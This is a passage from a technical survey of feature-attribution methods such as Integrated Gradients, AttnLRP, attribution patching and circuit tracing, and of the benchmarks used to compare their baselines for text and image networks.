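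One version of DIG picks the anchor that needs the smallest correction, and another picks the anchor with the most numbers already in range. Sanyal and Ren tested both on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, using three collections of film reviews and the padding token as the baseline. For DistilBERT on short reviews, removing the 20% of words that IG scored highest lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.248 on average, while removing the 20% that DIG scored highest lowered it by up to 0.310. They count DIG as better in eight of the nine combinations of model and review collection, although it does slightly worse on a few individual measures. IG did better for RoBERTa on long reviews, even though DIG's path ran closer to real words.

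Closeness to words may not explain the improvement. Sanyal and Ren also tried anchors picked at random from the whole vocabulary. For DistilBERT, these achieved about 90% of DIG's gain over IG on long reviews and about 65% on another collection, measured by the change in log-probability. Leaving the straight line seems to have helped more than searching for neighbours did. In a separate study, people ranked DIG's highlighted words above IG's as justifications of a prediction, but this only measures how convincing the highlights looked.

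Adding anchors in DIG, unlike adding steps in IG, makes the path longer and the error larger, so users have to insert points between the anchors instead. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* argues that the path can also change the meaning of the sentence. Words used in similar contexts often have similar embeddings, so a path that starts at "good" might well pass near "bad". Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, propose a different path near real words and report better results on almost all their measures for both sentiment classification and question answering.

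### Planted clues

Tests that remove words can't show which words a network should have used. Bastings and colleagues solved this by planting the answer. They took three collections of texts, two of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and added copies of some texts with invented tokens inserted. In these copies, the tokens determined the label in one of three ways:

- a single token gave the label away,
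- a token gave it away only if another special token was also present,
- the order of two tokens gave it away.

They trained an LSTM and a BERT model on each of the nine mixtures. On new texts with planted tokens, the models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were right only half the time. The trained models must therefore have been using the planted tokens. A good attribution method should rank those tokens first, one or two of them depending on the rule. The table gives the share of planted tokens among the top one or two, averaged over the nine mixtures, with logits as the score:

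| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Input times gradient | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| IG, padding baseline | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| IG, unknown-token baseline | 0.84 | – |
| IG, mask baseline | – | 0.65 |

The baseline mattered little for the LSTM but a lot for BERT. When a single token revealed the label of a long film review, IG found that token 99% of the time with the mask baseline, 59% with zeros and 28% with padding. Using probabilities instead of logits made IG with the mask baseline considerably worse. Taking 1,000 steps instead of 100 rarely helped.

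For BERT, the length of the plain gradient, which needs no baseline, beat every version of IG. Taking the mean of the gradient's components instead of its length was nearly useless. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why an earlier study, which used the mean, found planted tokens only 12–13% of the time.

These results are unusually clear because the right answer is known. But each comes from a single training run, and the planted rules are much simpler than most of what a language model learns. The test also measures only whether a method finds the important tokens, not whether it gets their signs or sizes right, which favors scoring tokens by the gradient's length.

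### Why normalisation hides a token's contribution

Input times gradient has a particular problem in transformers, the type of network behind BERT and current language models. These networks repeatedly rescale their vectors to a standard size. Suppose a layer divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, and the score is 5 times the first number of the result, so 5·0.6 = 3. The gradient at (3, 4) is (0.64, −0.48), and input times gradient gives

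3·0.64 + 4·(−0.48) = 0

The vector produced the whole score but receives zero attribution, because the layer divides out any slight increase in the vector's length and the score stays the same. In real transformers, this cancellation is less complete because some connections bypass these layers.

Normalisation may also explain why IG with a zero baseline did exactly as well as input times gradient on BERT, which normalises its embeddings before the first layer. If the path from zero only changes a vector's length, the first layer receives nearly the same normalised vector at every point along it, so averaging the gradients gives the same token ranking as using the gradient at the input itself.

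*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with special rules for layer-wise relevance propagation. In a normalisation layer, it treats the divisor as a constant. In the example, the score then behaves like 5·x1/5, and the vector gets 3·1 = 3, the full score. When the network multiplies two signals, the method gives each half the credit. This split is the Shapley value with a baseline of zero, so these rules have a hidden baseline too.

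Attention layers, which control how much each token draws on the others, also use a softmax. If all N of its inputs are zero, softmax still returns 1/N for each, so AttnLRP assigns part of the score there to a constant. *Revisiting LRP* points out that attributions from earlier propagation methods for transformers also don't add up to the score, because those methods ignore the positional encoding, which marks each token's position in the text.

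### Attribution in large language models

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with gradient methods on three language models, explaining logits in each case. They ran IG with 20 steps and otherwise the default settings of a software package called Zennit, which uses an all-zero baseline. For LLaMA 2, they replaced tokens in order of attribution, once from the most relevant and once from the least relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. For Mixtral and Flan-T5, they checked how often the highest-scoring token lay within the passage that answered a question:

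| Method | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Input times gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| IG | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP scored best in every column, with one backward pass instead of IG's 20. But the comparison puts IG at a disadvantage, because 20 steps are few for such models when even the 2017 translation network needed at least 100, and nobody tried another baseline. On Flan-T5, IG scored far below input times gradient, which suggests that something was wrong with this setup.

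A year later, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, left IG out altogether. Without a known answer, they argue, users have no way to tune its baseline or number of steps, and it takes more computation. Their own test does have a known answer. In a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", the next verb should be "are" and not "is", because of "keys". Using 29,000 natural sentences, they explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms and measured how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

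| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |
| Gradient, size | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Input times gradient | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| LRP, attention weights held constant | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |

The size of the gradient worked well on BERT, as it had with the planted clues, but was barely better than chance on Llama. Advice based on BERT therefore doesn't carry over to newer models. AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama but not on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues can't yet explain why. A model might pick the right verb from some other word, such as "these", and then a faithful map would be scored as wrong. That can hardly explain gaps as large as those on Llama.

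Tests without a known answer need more caution. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows that a method can score better because the altered text keeps more of the original information, and proposes comparing methods at equal amounts of retained information. In *DMDIntel* (2026), which replaces the top tokens with spaces, IG does well on hate speech because it picks out explicit slurs, but it misses words whose importance depends on context. Some comparisons are also very small. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) covers six models but only seven prompts.

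### Explaining a model's mistakes

Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP to find out why models fail standard tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and multi-step tasks. They explained the logit of the first wrong token minus that of a correct alternative. This contrast is between two outputs, so it doesn't require a second prompt. However, the correct token had to be one that would lead the model to a correct answer, and they found one for only about 200 of 926 failures.

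In one case, Qwen3-0.6B was told to write a travel plan without commas but wrote a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the instructions should have counted strongly against that choice, but its attribution wasn't negative, whereas in the larger Qwen3-4B it clearly was. Across all four tests, the most common pattern was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. In every test except mathematics, the token heatmap alone seemed to be enough to identify the problem in most cases.

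The researchers judged this by reading the heatmaps, where it is easy to see a reason for a mistake once you know what the mistake was. They have better evidence from an experiment in which masking the top tokens, about two on average, was enough to stop the model from making the error.

Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained. After calculating that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, Qwen3-0.6B continued with the digit 0 instead of 1. No word in the prompt accounts for this error, and Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining it may require tracing the calculation through individual neurons.

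## Attribution patching inside language models

Word scores can show which parts of a prompt a language model relied on, but not how it used them. To learn that, researchers attribute the output to components inside the model. In a transformer, these are mainly attention heads, which copy information between tokens, and neurons, which process each token separately in layers called MLPs. Many researchers prefer learned features to neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To find these features, they train a small additional network, a sparse autoencoder, to represent a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. A circuit is a set of components and connections that produces a particular behaviour.

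### Swapping one component's activity

Activation patching measures what a component does by giving it the activity it has on a different prompt. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching* (2023), uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In the contrasting prompt Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The researcher

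1. runs the model on both prompts and saves the activity of every component,
2. runs it again on one prompt, but replaces one component's activity with the saved value from the other,
3. records how much the score changes.

If a component has the same activity in both sentences, for example because it recognises English text, swapping that activity changes nothing.

Nanda mostly copies activity from the original prompt into the contrasting one, which tests whether a component is enough to bring back "Mary". *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) copies in the other direction, which tests whether the model needs the component. The results can differ. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, copying into the contrasting prompt reveals both heads, while copying into the original reveals neither. If the answer requires both heads, only copying into the original reveals them.

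Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component it tests. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, because they count each neuron separately at every token.

### A linear estimate for all components

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Let a be a component's activity in the run that the researcher alters, a* its activity on the other prompt, and M the score. For a small change, the first-order Taylor approximation is

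M(a*) − M(a) ≈ (a* − a) · ∂M/∂a

Attribution patching uses two forward passes to get the activations a and a* for every component, and one backward pass to get all the gradients. Nanda gives the example of GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each of 100 tokens takes 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes about as much computation as four forward passes, or about 30,000 times less.

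Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that this formula is essentially input times gradient with a baseline. The input is the component's activity, and the baseline is its activity on the contrasting prompt. Only the sign differs, because the formula gives the effect of removing the original activity. Nanda's version takes the gradient at the baseline, on the contrasting prompt.

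Suppose the score on the original prompt is 3, and three components have the following activity (the numbers are invented, and real heads have many more than two):

| Component | Original prompt | Contrasting prompt | Gradient | Estimated change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | (2, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0.5, 0.8) | −3·0.5 + 0·0.8 = −1.5 |
| Head 2 | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (0.9, 0.4) | 0 |
| Neuron | 0.4 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.6·(−0.5) = −0.3 |

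Swapping head 1 would remove about half the preference for "Mary". Head 2 might encode where the two names first appear, which is the same in both sentences. Its attribution is zero despite its steep gradient, as the missingness rule requires.

On GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates closely matched activation patching for the outputs of heads and most layers. They were poor for the first MLP layer and for the residual stream, the running total that carries all the information about a token from layer to layer. A linear approximation suits small changes, and replacing the whole residual stream is a large one. Normalisation makes the approximation less accurate, so Nanda suggests treating the normalisation divisor as a constant, as AttnLRP does.

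### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Researchers can check the highest-ranked components with real activation patching and find any whose effects were overestimated. They are unlikely to check components near the bottom of the ranking, so underestimating an important one is the more serious error. Kramár and colleagues identify two common causes of underestimation.

Attribution patching can be inaccurate when the attention softmax saturates. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector from one token with key vectors from others. Suppose the comparison produces a number s, the head gives "Mary" the attention weight w = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and "John" the rest, and it adds 6w − 3 to the score. On the original prompt s is 6 and w is 0.998, while on the contrasting prompt s is −6 and w is 0.002. Replacing the original s with the contrasting one therefore lowers the score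 by 5.97. But the gradient at s = 6 is only 0.0148, so the estimated change is −12 · 0.0148 = −0.18.

The improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights with the swapped query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. Here that gives (0.0025 − 0.9975) · 6 = −5.97, which is exact because the rest of the example is linear. Applying this correction to all the queries and keys in a model takes less computation than two forward passes.

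The other cause is cancellation. A component may raise the score by 10 directly, while a later layer responds to it and lowers the score by 9, so its true effect is 1. If the linear estimate of the later layer's effect is −9.99 instead of −9, the estimated total is 0.01 and the component seems irrelevant.

AtP\* addresses this by running the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that reacts raises the estimate to 10. In a model with 12 layers, the final value is about 0.92. This is so close to 1 only by luck, but the component no longer disappears from the ranking.

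Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Even plain attribution patching found the important components with less computation than any of the alternatives, such as patching random groups of components. Recomputing the attention weights removed most of the serious misses among queries and keys. The extra backward passes found a few important neurons that would otherwise have been missed, but they helped less with averages over many prompts, because cancellation varies by prompt. The tests measured how well the methods rank components, so they don't show that the estimated effects are the right size.

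### Integrated Gradients between two prompts

Finding a circuit also means finding the connections between components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections. Edge attribution patching scores each one by multiplying the difference in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. Syed, Rager and Conmy report in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that this simple method beat the existing automated ones.

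Hanna and colleagues replaced the single gradient with an average, as in Integrated Gradients (IG). Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in five steps and computes the gradient for each blend:

score of a connection = (z*_u − z_u) · (1/m) · Σ ∂L/∂z_v at the blend k/m, for k = 1, …, m

Here z_u and z*_u are the sender's outputs on the original and contrasting prompts, z_v is the receiver's input, L is the loss and m is the number of steps. Averaging helps with saturation and also allows a loss that measures how far the model's output has moved from its original output. The gradient of that loss is zero on the original prompt, so plain attribution patching would give every connection a score of zero.

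However, EAP-IG lacks IG's completeness, because the embeddings move in a straight line but the activity inside the model generally doesn't. Suppose the embedding e goes from 0 to 1, a component's activity is z = e², and the score is z². The gradient of the score with respect to z is 2z, which averages 2/3 over the path. Multiplying this by the change in z, which is 1, gives an attribution of 2/3, but the score rises by 1.

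Hanna and colleagues also describe a similar method, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2024 in their work on circuits of learned features. This method moves a layer's internal activity itself in a straight line, which restores completeness for that layer. In the attention example, averaging the gradient at five points between s = −6 and s = 6 gives −5.90, close to the true −5.97. But each layer needs its own set of passes, so the method gets slower as models get deeper.

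To compare the methods, Hanna and colleagues kept only the best-scoring connections in GPT-2 small and gave all the others their activity from the contrasting prompt. If the circuit is faithful, the model's behaviour hardly changes. On subject–verb agreement, circuits from plain edge attribution patching failed completely until they had 1,000 connections, partly because the method missed an essential connection from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which EAP-IG found. When the task was to name a capital city's country, EAP-IG recovered at least 20 percentage points more of the model's performance at every circuit size. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, both methods levelled off at about 60%, while real activation patching quickly passed 80%.

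### The circuit benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, extended this test to four models and four kinds of task. They built circuits of many sizes and averaged how far each one's behaviour was from the full model's, so 0 is perfect. They also trained a small model to contain a known circuit, and measured how well each method ranked its connections above the others, with 1 as a perfect score:

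| Method and baseline | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen 2.5 | Names, Llama 3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| One gradient, average activity | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| One gradient, "optimal" constants | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – | 0.77 |
| One gradient, contrasting prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
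| IG along the embeddings, contrasting prompt | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| IG along the activity, contrasting prompt | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

(The "optimal" constants are replacement values chosen to harm the model's performance on the task as little as possible.)

On GPT-2 small, the contrasting prompt scores far better than average activity, but Mueller and colleagues say this is expected because the test also uses contrasting prompts to switch off the connections outside the circuit. In the comparison with the known circuit, which doesn't depend on switching anything off, average activity did slightly better. That is only one small model, but it is a good reason not to use the other columns to decide which baseline is better.

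Mueller and colleagues rate IG along the embeddings best overall. Its average distance from the full model over the eleven combinations of model and task is 0.068, against 0.075 for a single gradient with the same baseline, but this lead comes entirely from the names task on Qwen. IG has a clearer advantage on a second measure, which gives higher scores to circuits that favour the correct answer, and beat the single gradient there in all eleven cases.

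Exact activation patching scored 0.28 on the known circuit, worse than random. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. If so, even a perfect estimate of activation patching could produce a poor circuit.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes later entries that improved some of the scores. One team averaged several methods and raised the second measure on GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team discarded connections whose scores changed sign when it resampled the training examples. This filtering matched or beat the earlier methods in most cases, but it did worse on multiple-choice questions with Llama, where its distance from the full model was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for a single gradient.

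Other researchers are trying to improve the estimate itself. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction. Adding the next term of the Taylor series is not always enough, however. In the attention example, it changes the estimate only from −0.18 to −1.24. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) presents a method that patches a few components exactly, learns how their estimates are wrong, and uses this to correct the rest. It also cautions that accurate estimates for separate components don't guarantee a faithful circuit.

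### Attribution graphs

Another way to remove the error is to make the model linear. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which introduced attribution graphs. For a given prompt, they

1. replace the MLP layers with learned features that imitate them,
2. add an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce,
3. fix every attention weight and normalisation divisor at its value for this prompt,
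4. multiply each feature's activity by the rate at which it changes the input of each later feature.

With these parts fixed, the input to a feature is a weighted sum of the activities of earlier features, plus the error terms and constants. If two earlier features have activities of 2 and 1 and weights of 1.5 and −0.5, they contribute 3 and −0.5. These contributions are input times gradient with a baseline of zero, which here means that a feature is off. They are exact because the sum is linear in the activities.

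These attributions are exact only for the altered model, and the fixed parts get no credit. In the sentence about John and Mary, a graph can show information about "Mary" passing through a head to the output, but not why the head attended to "Mary" rather than "John", because the attention weight is held constant. In the earlier example, s would get an attribution of 0, although swapping it changes the score by 5.97. To find out how the model chose between the names, a researcher has to study the attention separately.

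### Zero, average or contrasting activity

The three invented components from earlier show how much the baseline matters. Suppose their average activities over many texts are (0.5, 0), (1, 1) and 0.2. The estimated effects of replacing their activity are:

| Baseline | Head 1 | Head 2 | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompt | −1.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Zero | −1.8 | −3.5 | 0.2 |
| Average activity | −1.55 | −2.2 | 0.1 |

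Head 2 goes from irrelevant to most important, and the neuron's effect changes sign. The contrasting prompt isolates what makes the model prefer "Mary" when John gives the bag. The other baselines also credit whatever the model needs for both sentences.

A zero baseline is practical because it requires no second prompt. Nanda uses it when multiplying attention weights by their gradients to get a quick view of how information moves through any text. An attention weight of zero means that the head ignores a token, and most learned features are zero most of the time. For the raw activity of a head, however, zero may be a value that never occurs. Hanna and colleagues cite a warning that such values can break a model even when the component is unimportant. Average activity is usually closer to normal, though it too may never occur.

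A contrasting prompt gives each component a value it actually takes, but the researcher has to write the prompt, and its wording affects the result. Mueller and colleagues note that if a random third name replaces one of the two names, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one. If the prompts are instead a symmetrical pair that score 3 and −3, a swap that only destroys the information about names moves the score to 0, which looks like half the effect. Zhang and Nanda, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little consensus on such choices.

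Cui and Fan argue that an internal baseline should always be computed from an input baseline. If f₁ is the part of the network up to some layer, the baseline for that layer should be f₁(x′), where x′ is a possible input. They object to methods that set a layer's baseline to zero because nobody can say which input, if any, would produce those zeros. Their experiments on image networks don't isolate the effect of the zero baseline, since the method they criticise also uses a single gradient where theirs uses hundreds.

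A problem that Apollo Research describes is a better argument for their rule. Suppose a ReLU receives −2 on half of all inputs and 2 on the other half. Its average input is 0, which would give an output of 0, but its average output is 1. If averages are the baselines, attributions to the ReLU's input account for its output relative to 0, while the next layer's baseline for that output is 1, so the attributions don't add up from layer to layer. Baselines of zero can fail too, because a sigmoid returns 0.5 when its input is 0. A contrasting prompt avoids the problem because a single forward pass on that prompt produces the baselines for every layer.

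The rule matters for tracing a change in the output back through every layer to the prompt, but it is less compelling for finding out what one component does. Even with a contrasting prompt, activation patching combines one component's activity from one sentence with everything else from another, and usually no prompt would produce that combination. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, conclude that IG can't be applied to attention weights alone, because the weights depend on the features they act on. That follows if every internal state must come from a real input. But a researcher can hold the features fixed and change only the weights, and the integral then correctly gives the effect of that intervention.

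## Pixel-removal benchmarks and whether they can choose a baseline

On GPT-2 small, the contrasting prompt looked like the best baseline, but the benchmark also used contrasting prompts to switch connections off. The usual tests of heatmaps for photographs have the same weakness. They remove the pixels with the highest attributions and measure how far the network's score falls. Because a network needs a value for every pixel, these tests have to replace the removed pixels with other values, which are themselves a baseline.

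In a deletion test, the tester

1. ranks the pixels by attribution, highest first,
2. replaces the top few per cent with a chosen value, such as grey,
3. runs the network and records the score of the class,
4. repeats this further down the ranking until no original pixels remain,
5. averages the recorded scores.

A low average is good, because the score should fall quickly if the heatmap ranks the important pixels highest. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a high average is good. Some studies report the insertion score minus the deletion score, as Kim and colleagues did when they compared baselines for Spectral IG.

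### Ranking the image baselines

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used removal tests to compare baselines on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. Two of the tests replaced the top-ranked pixels, one with the mean colour and the other with a blurred copy, and tracked the logit as a fraction of its original value. In most tests, the logit fell fastest when the baselines were training photographs or uniform noise. But when the replacement was a blur, a blurred baseline did equally well. Sturmfels and colleagues wonder whether uniform noise would gain a similar advantage if noise replaced the pixels, but they didn't test this.

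Replacing scattered pixels also leaves a lot of information behind, because a pixel's neighbours reveal roughly what colour it was. A second pair of tests therefore replaced a whole box around each heatmap's centre of mass. In these tests, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than a map of random numbers. A random map's centre of mass lies near the middle of the photograph, where the object usually is.

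The comparison also gave every baseline 500 samples, although a constant colour needs fewer than a distribution does to give a stable result.

### The replacement can decide the winner

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested how much pixel-removal benchmarks depend on what replaces the removed pixels. The researchers computed 14,000 explanations for an ImageNet network and repeated the tests with 11 replacements, including zeros, the mean colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of attribution methods on the deletion test changed greatly from one replacement to another.

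They also prove that the best method can depend on the replacement even in a linear model. Take f = 3·x1 + x2 at the input (1, 5), where the score is 8. The gradient is (3, 1), so a saliency map ranks x1 first. Input times gradient gives (3, 5) and ranks x2 first. Removing the features one after the other gives these scores:

| Replacement | x1 removed first | x2 removed first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
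| Zero | 8, 5, 0 | 8, 3, 0 | Input times gradient |
| Each value lowered by 1 | 8, 5, 4 | 8, 7, 4 | Gradient |

Insertion produces the same winners. With zero as the replacement, restoring x2 first raises the score from 0 to 5 and then to 8, while restoring x1 first raises it from 0 to 3 and then to 8.

Replacing x_i with r_i lowers a linear model's score by w_i·(x_i − r_i), so the best ranking orders the features by these amounts, which are the Integrated Gradients (IG) attributions for the baseline r. In the second row of the table, the replacement values are (0, 4), and IG with that baseline gives (3, 1). A deletion test therefore can't be used to choose a baseline for a linear model, because no baseline can score better than the one that matches the test's replacement values.

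(Picard and colleagues' own second case adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature, and they conclude that the gradient ranking is best. The proof has a sign error. Such noise raises a feature by ½ on average, so removing the features with the largest weights first raises the score fastest and gives the worst deletion result. The conclusion holds for noise that lowers the features, as in the table.)

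Insertion rankings changed much less with the replacement, but this is only weak evidence that they are reliable. Picard and colleagues compared the network's internal activity for each altered image with its activity for the closest training image. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data. An insertion test starts from such an image, so it favours heatmaps that quickly restore something the network can handle. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data. When one score was subtracted from the other, the ranking of 12 methods still depended on which of 10 replacements was used.

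Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information without making the image strange, and none of the 11 replacements did both well. The network confidently assigned classes to most of the images made entirely of replacement values, although people would see nothing in them. An image generator could fill the gaps more realistically, but it may restore the evidence that was removed. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, the generator replaces the snow with more snow and the score barely falls.

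They search for an image that brings all the activity in the network's second-to-last layer close to zero. This image was a better compromise than the other replacements, but it differs from network to network. A test that uses it still has a baseline, although a person no longer picks the baseline's colour.

### Retraining after removal

When pixels are removed, a network's score can fall because those pixels mattered or because the damaged photographs differ from the ones it was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) separates the two causes by training a new network on the damaged photographs. When 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, chosen at random, were replaced, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained on such photographs still reached 63.53%, so most of the original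 fall came from the mismatch with the training images.

In their test, called remove and retrain (ROAR), they replace the top-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the mean colour, train a network from scratch and measure its accuracy. A good ranking should make accuracy fall a lot. They applied the test to 18 attribution methods and variants on three collections of photographs, and trained five networks for each setting.

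Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and IG did no better than a random ranking. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared maps did far better, while ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map. Hooker and colleagues tested IG only with a black baseline and 25 steps, so its result may not hold for other settings.

Retraining the model after removing features can expose a bad ranking, as an artificial example shows. Only 4 of the 16 features carried information about the label, and the researchers deliberately ranked them last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which made this worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until the 12 useless features were gone.

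Correlated features cause a different error. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information and a network uses only the first. A faithful attribution gives the second no credit. But a new network trained without the first feature learns to use the second, so accuracy hardly changes and the attribution looks poor. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest removing different shares of the features, since accuracy should drop suddenly once the last copy is gone. The drop is easier to see with a few redundant features than in a photograph, where neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information.

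More fundamentally, retraining measures what information remains in the data, which may differ from what the original network used. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two independent coin flips, x1 and x2, and a label equal to x1. A map that always marks x1 gets the best possible score, even if it is computed without using a network. A map that varies with the network and sometimes marks x2 scores worse.

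They then showed something similar on real photographs. Blurring the attribution maps can't add information about the network, but it improved the retraining score in 76 of 81 comparisons, covering three image collections, nine kinds of map and three removal levels. It improved the score in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a variant designed to reduce the faults of such tests.

Song and colleagues trace this to the shape of the removed area. On bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 62% after removing 90% of the pixels at random, but only 5% after removing a random rectangle of the same size. A baseline that produces smoother maps could therefore score better on a retraining test even if its maps don't describe the network any more accurately.

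### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes two checks that need no replacement value. The main one randomises the network's weights, either cumulatively across layers or one layer at a time, and tests whether the attribution map changes. It should change, because the weights hold what the network has learned. For f = w1·x1 + w2·x2, the gradient is (w1, w2), so new weights give a new attribution. The second check compares the maps of a network trained on shuffled labels with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

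Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, proved insensitive to the weights and the training data, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). The test for sensitivity to the weights is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises a network's weights layer by layer, finds that its maps change a lot, and concludes that they show what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

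Binder and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that random maps do well in such randomisation checks. They also argued that randomising the upper layers preserves much of the strong activity from the lower layers, which may limit how much even a faithful map changes. Yona and Greenfeld objected in 2021 that the similarity between two maps can come from the task rather than the attribution method.

Sturmfels and colleagues constructed an extreme case of this by scattering noise across images of handwritten digits and making its brightness indicate the label. Expected gradients gave the same map for a network with over 99% accuracy as for one with random weights. The useful evidence was spread over the image, so this result doesn't make the method unreliable.

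The check could also favour one baseline over another for a poor reason. A black baseline gives every pixel in a black background an attribution of zero, and these zeros make any two IG maps look more alike.

### Networks with a known answer

Another approach is to build a task in which the tester knows part of the right answer, such as classifying the digits whose top left corner reveals the label. Sturmfels and colleagues compared expected gradients, which highlight that corner, with an edge detector followed by a blur. The edge detector doesn't use the network at all, but it traces the digit, as most people would expect a good explanation to do, so someone judging the two maps by eye would probably choose the edge detector's by mistake.

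Which baseline does better in this test depends on the colours the tester plants, because a black baseline misses the black corner of a 0 and a white one would miss the white corner of a 9.

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele controlled which parts of an image could affect the output. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a square and altered the network so that each class score depended on only one of them. Any attribution to the other three must therefore be wrong. Two opposite corners showed the same class, to detect methods that highlight every example of a class, even one that can't affect the score.

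Grad-CAM made this mistake. Plain gradients, input times gradient and IG were almost perfect, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. With an ordinary network, in which all four photographs could affect every score, these methods gave almost as much positive attribution outside the right photograph as inside it. Heavy smoothing made the IG maps more accurate than Grad-CAM's by this measure. But the right answer is less certain in an ordinary network, because the score for one dog may depend on similar features of another dog in the opposite corner.

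IG gives a disconnected pixel zero attribution with any baseline, so the altered networks can't help in choosing a baseline. Rao and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't check how attribution is distributed within the correct photograph, which is where the choice between a black and a white baseline matters.

### How much methods disagree

Without a generally accepted test, users often have to choose between conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods on four datasets. Four of the methods were gradient methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, input times gradient and IG. The other two were KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, and LIME, which fits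 a simple linear model to the network's outputs near the input.

On records of criminal defendants, each with seven features, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient with IG, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. This is expected because the first pair measures how the output responds to small changes in the input, while the second estimates how much each feature contributes to the output. Some of the measured disagreement therefore comes from comparing methods that measure different quantities.

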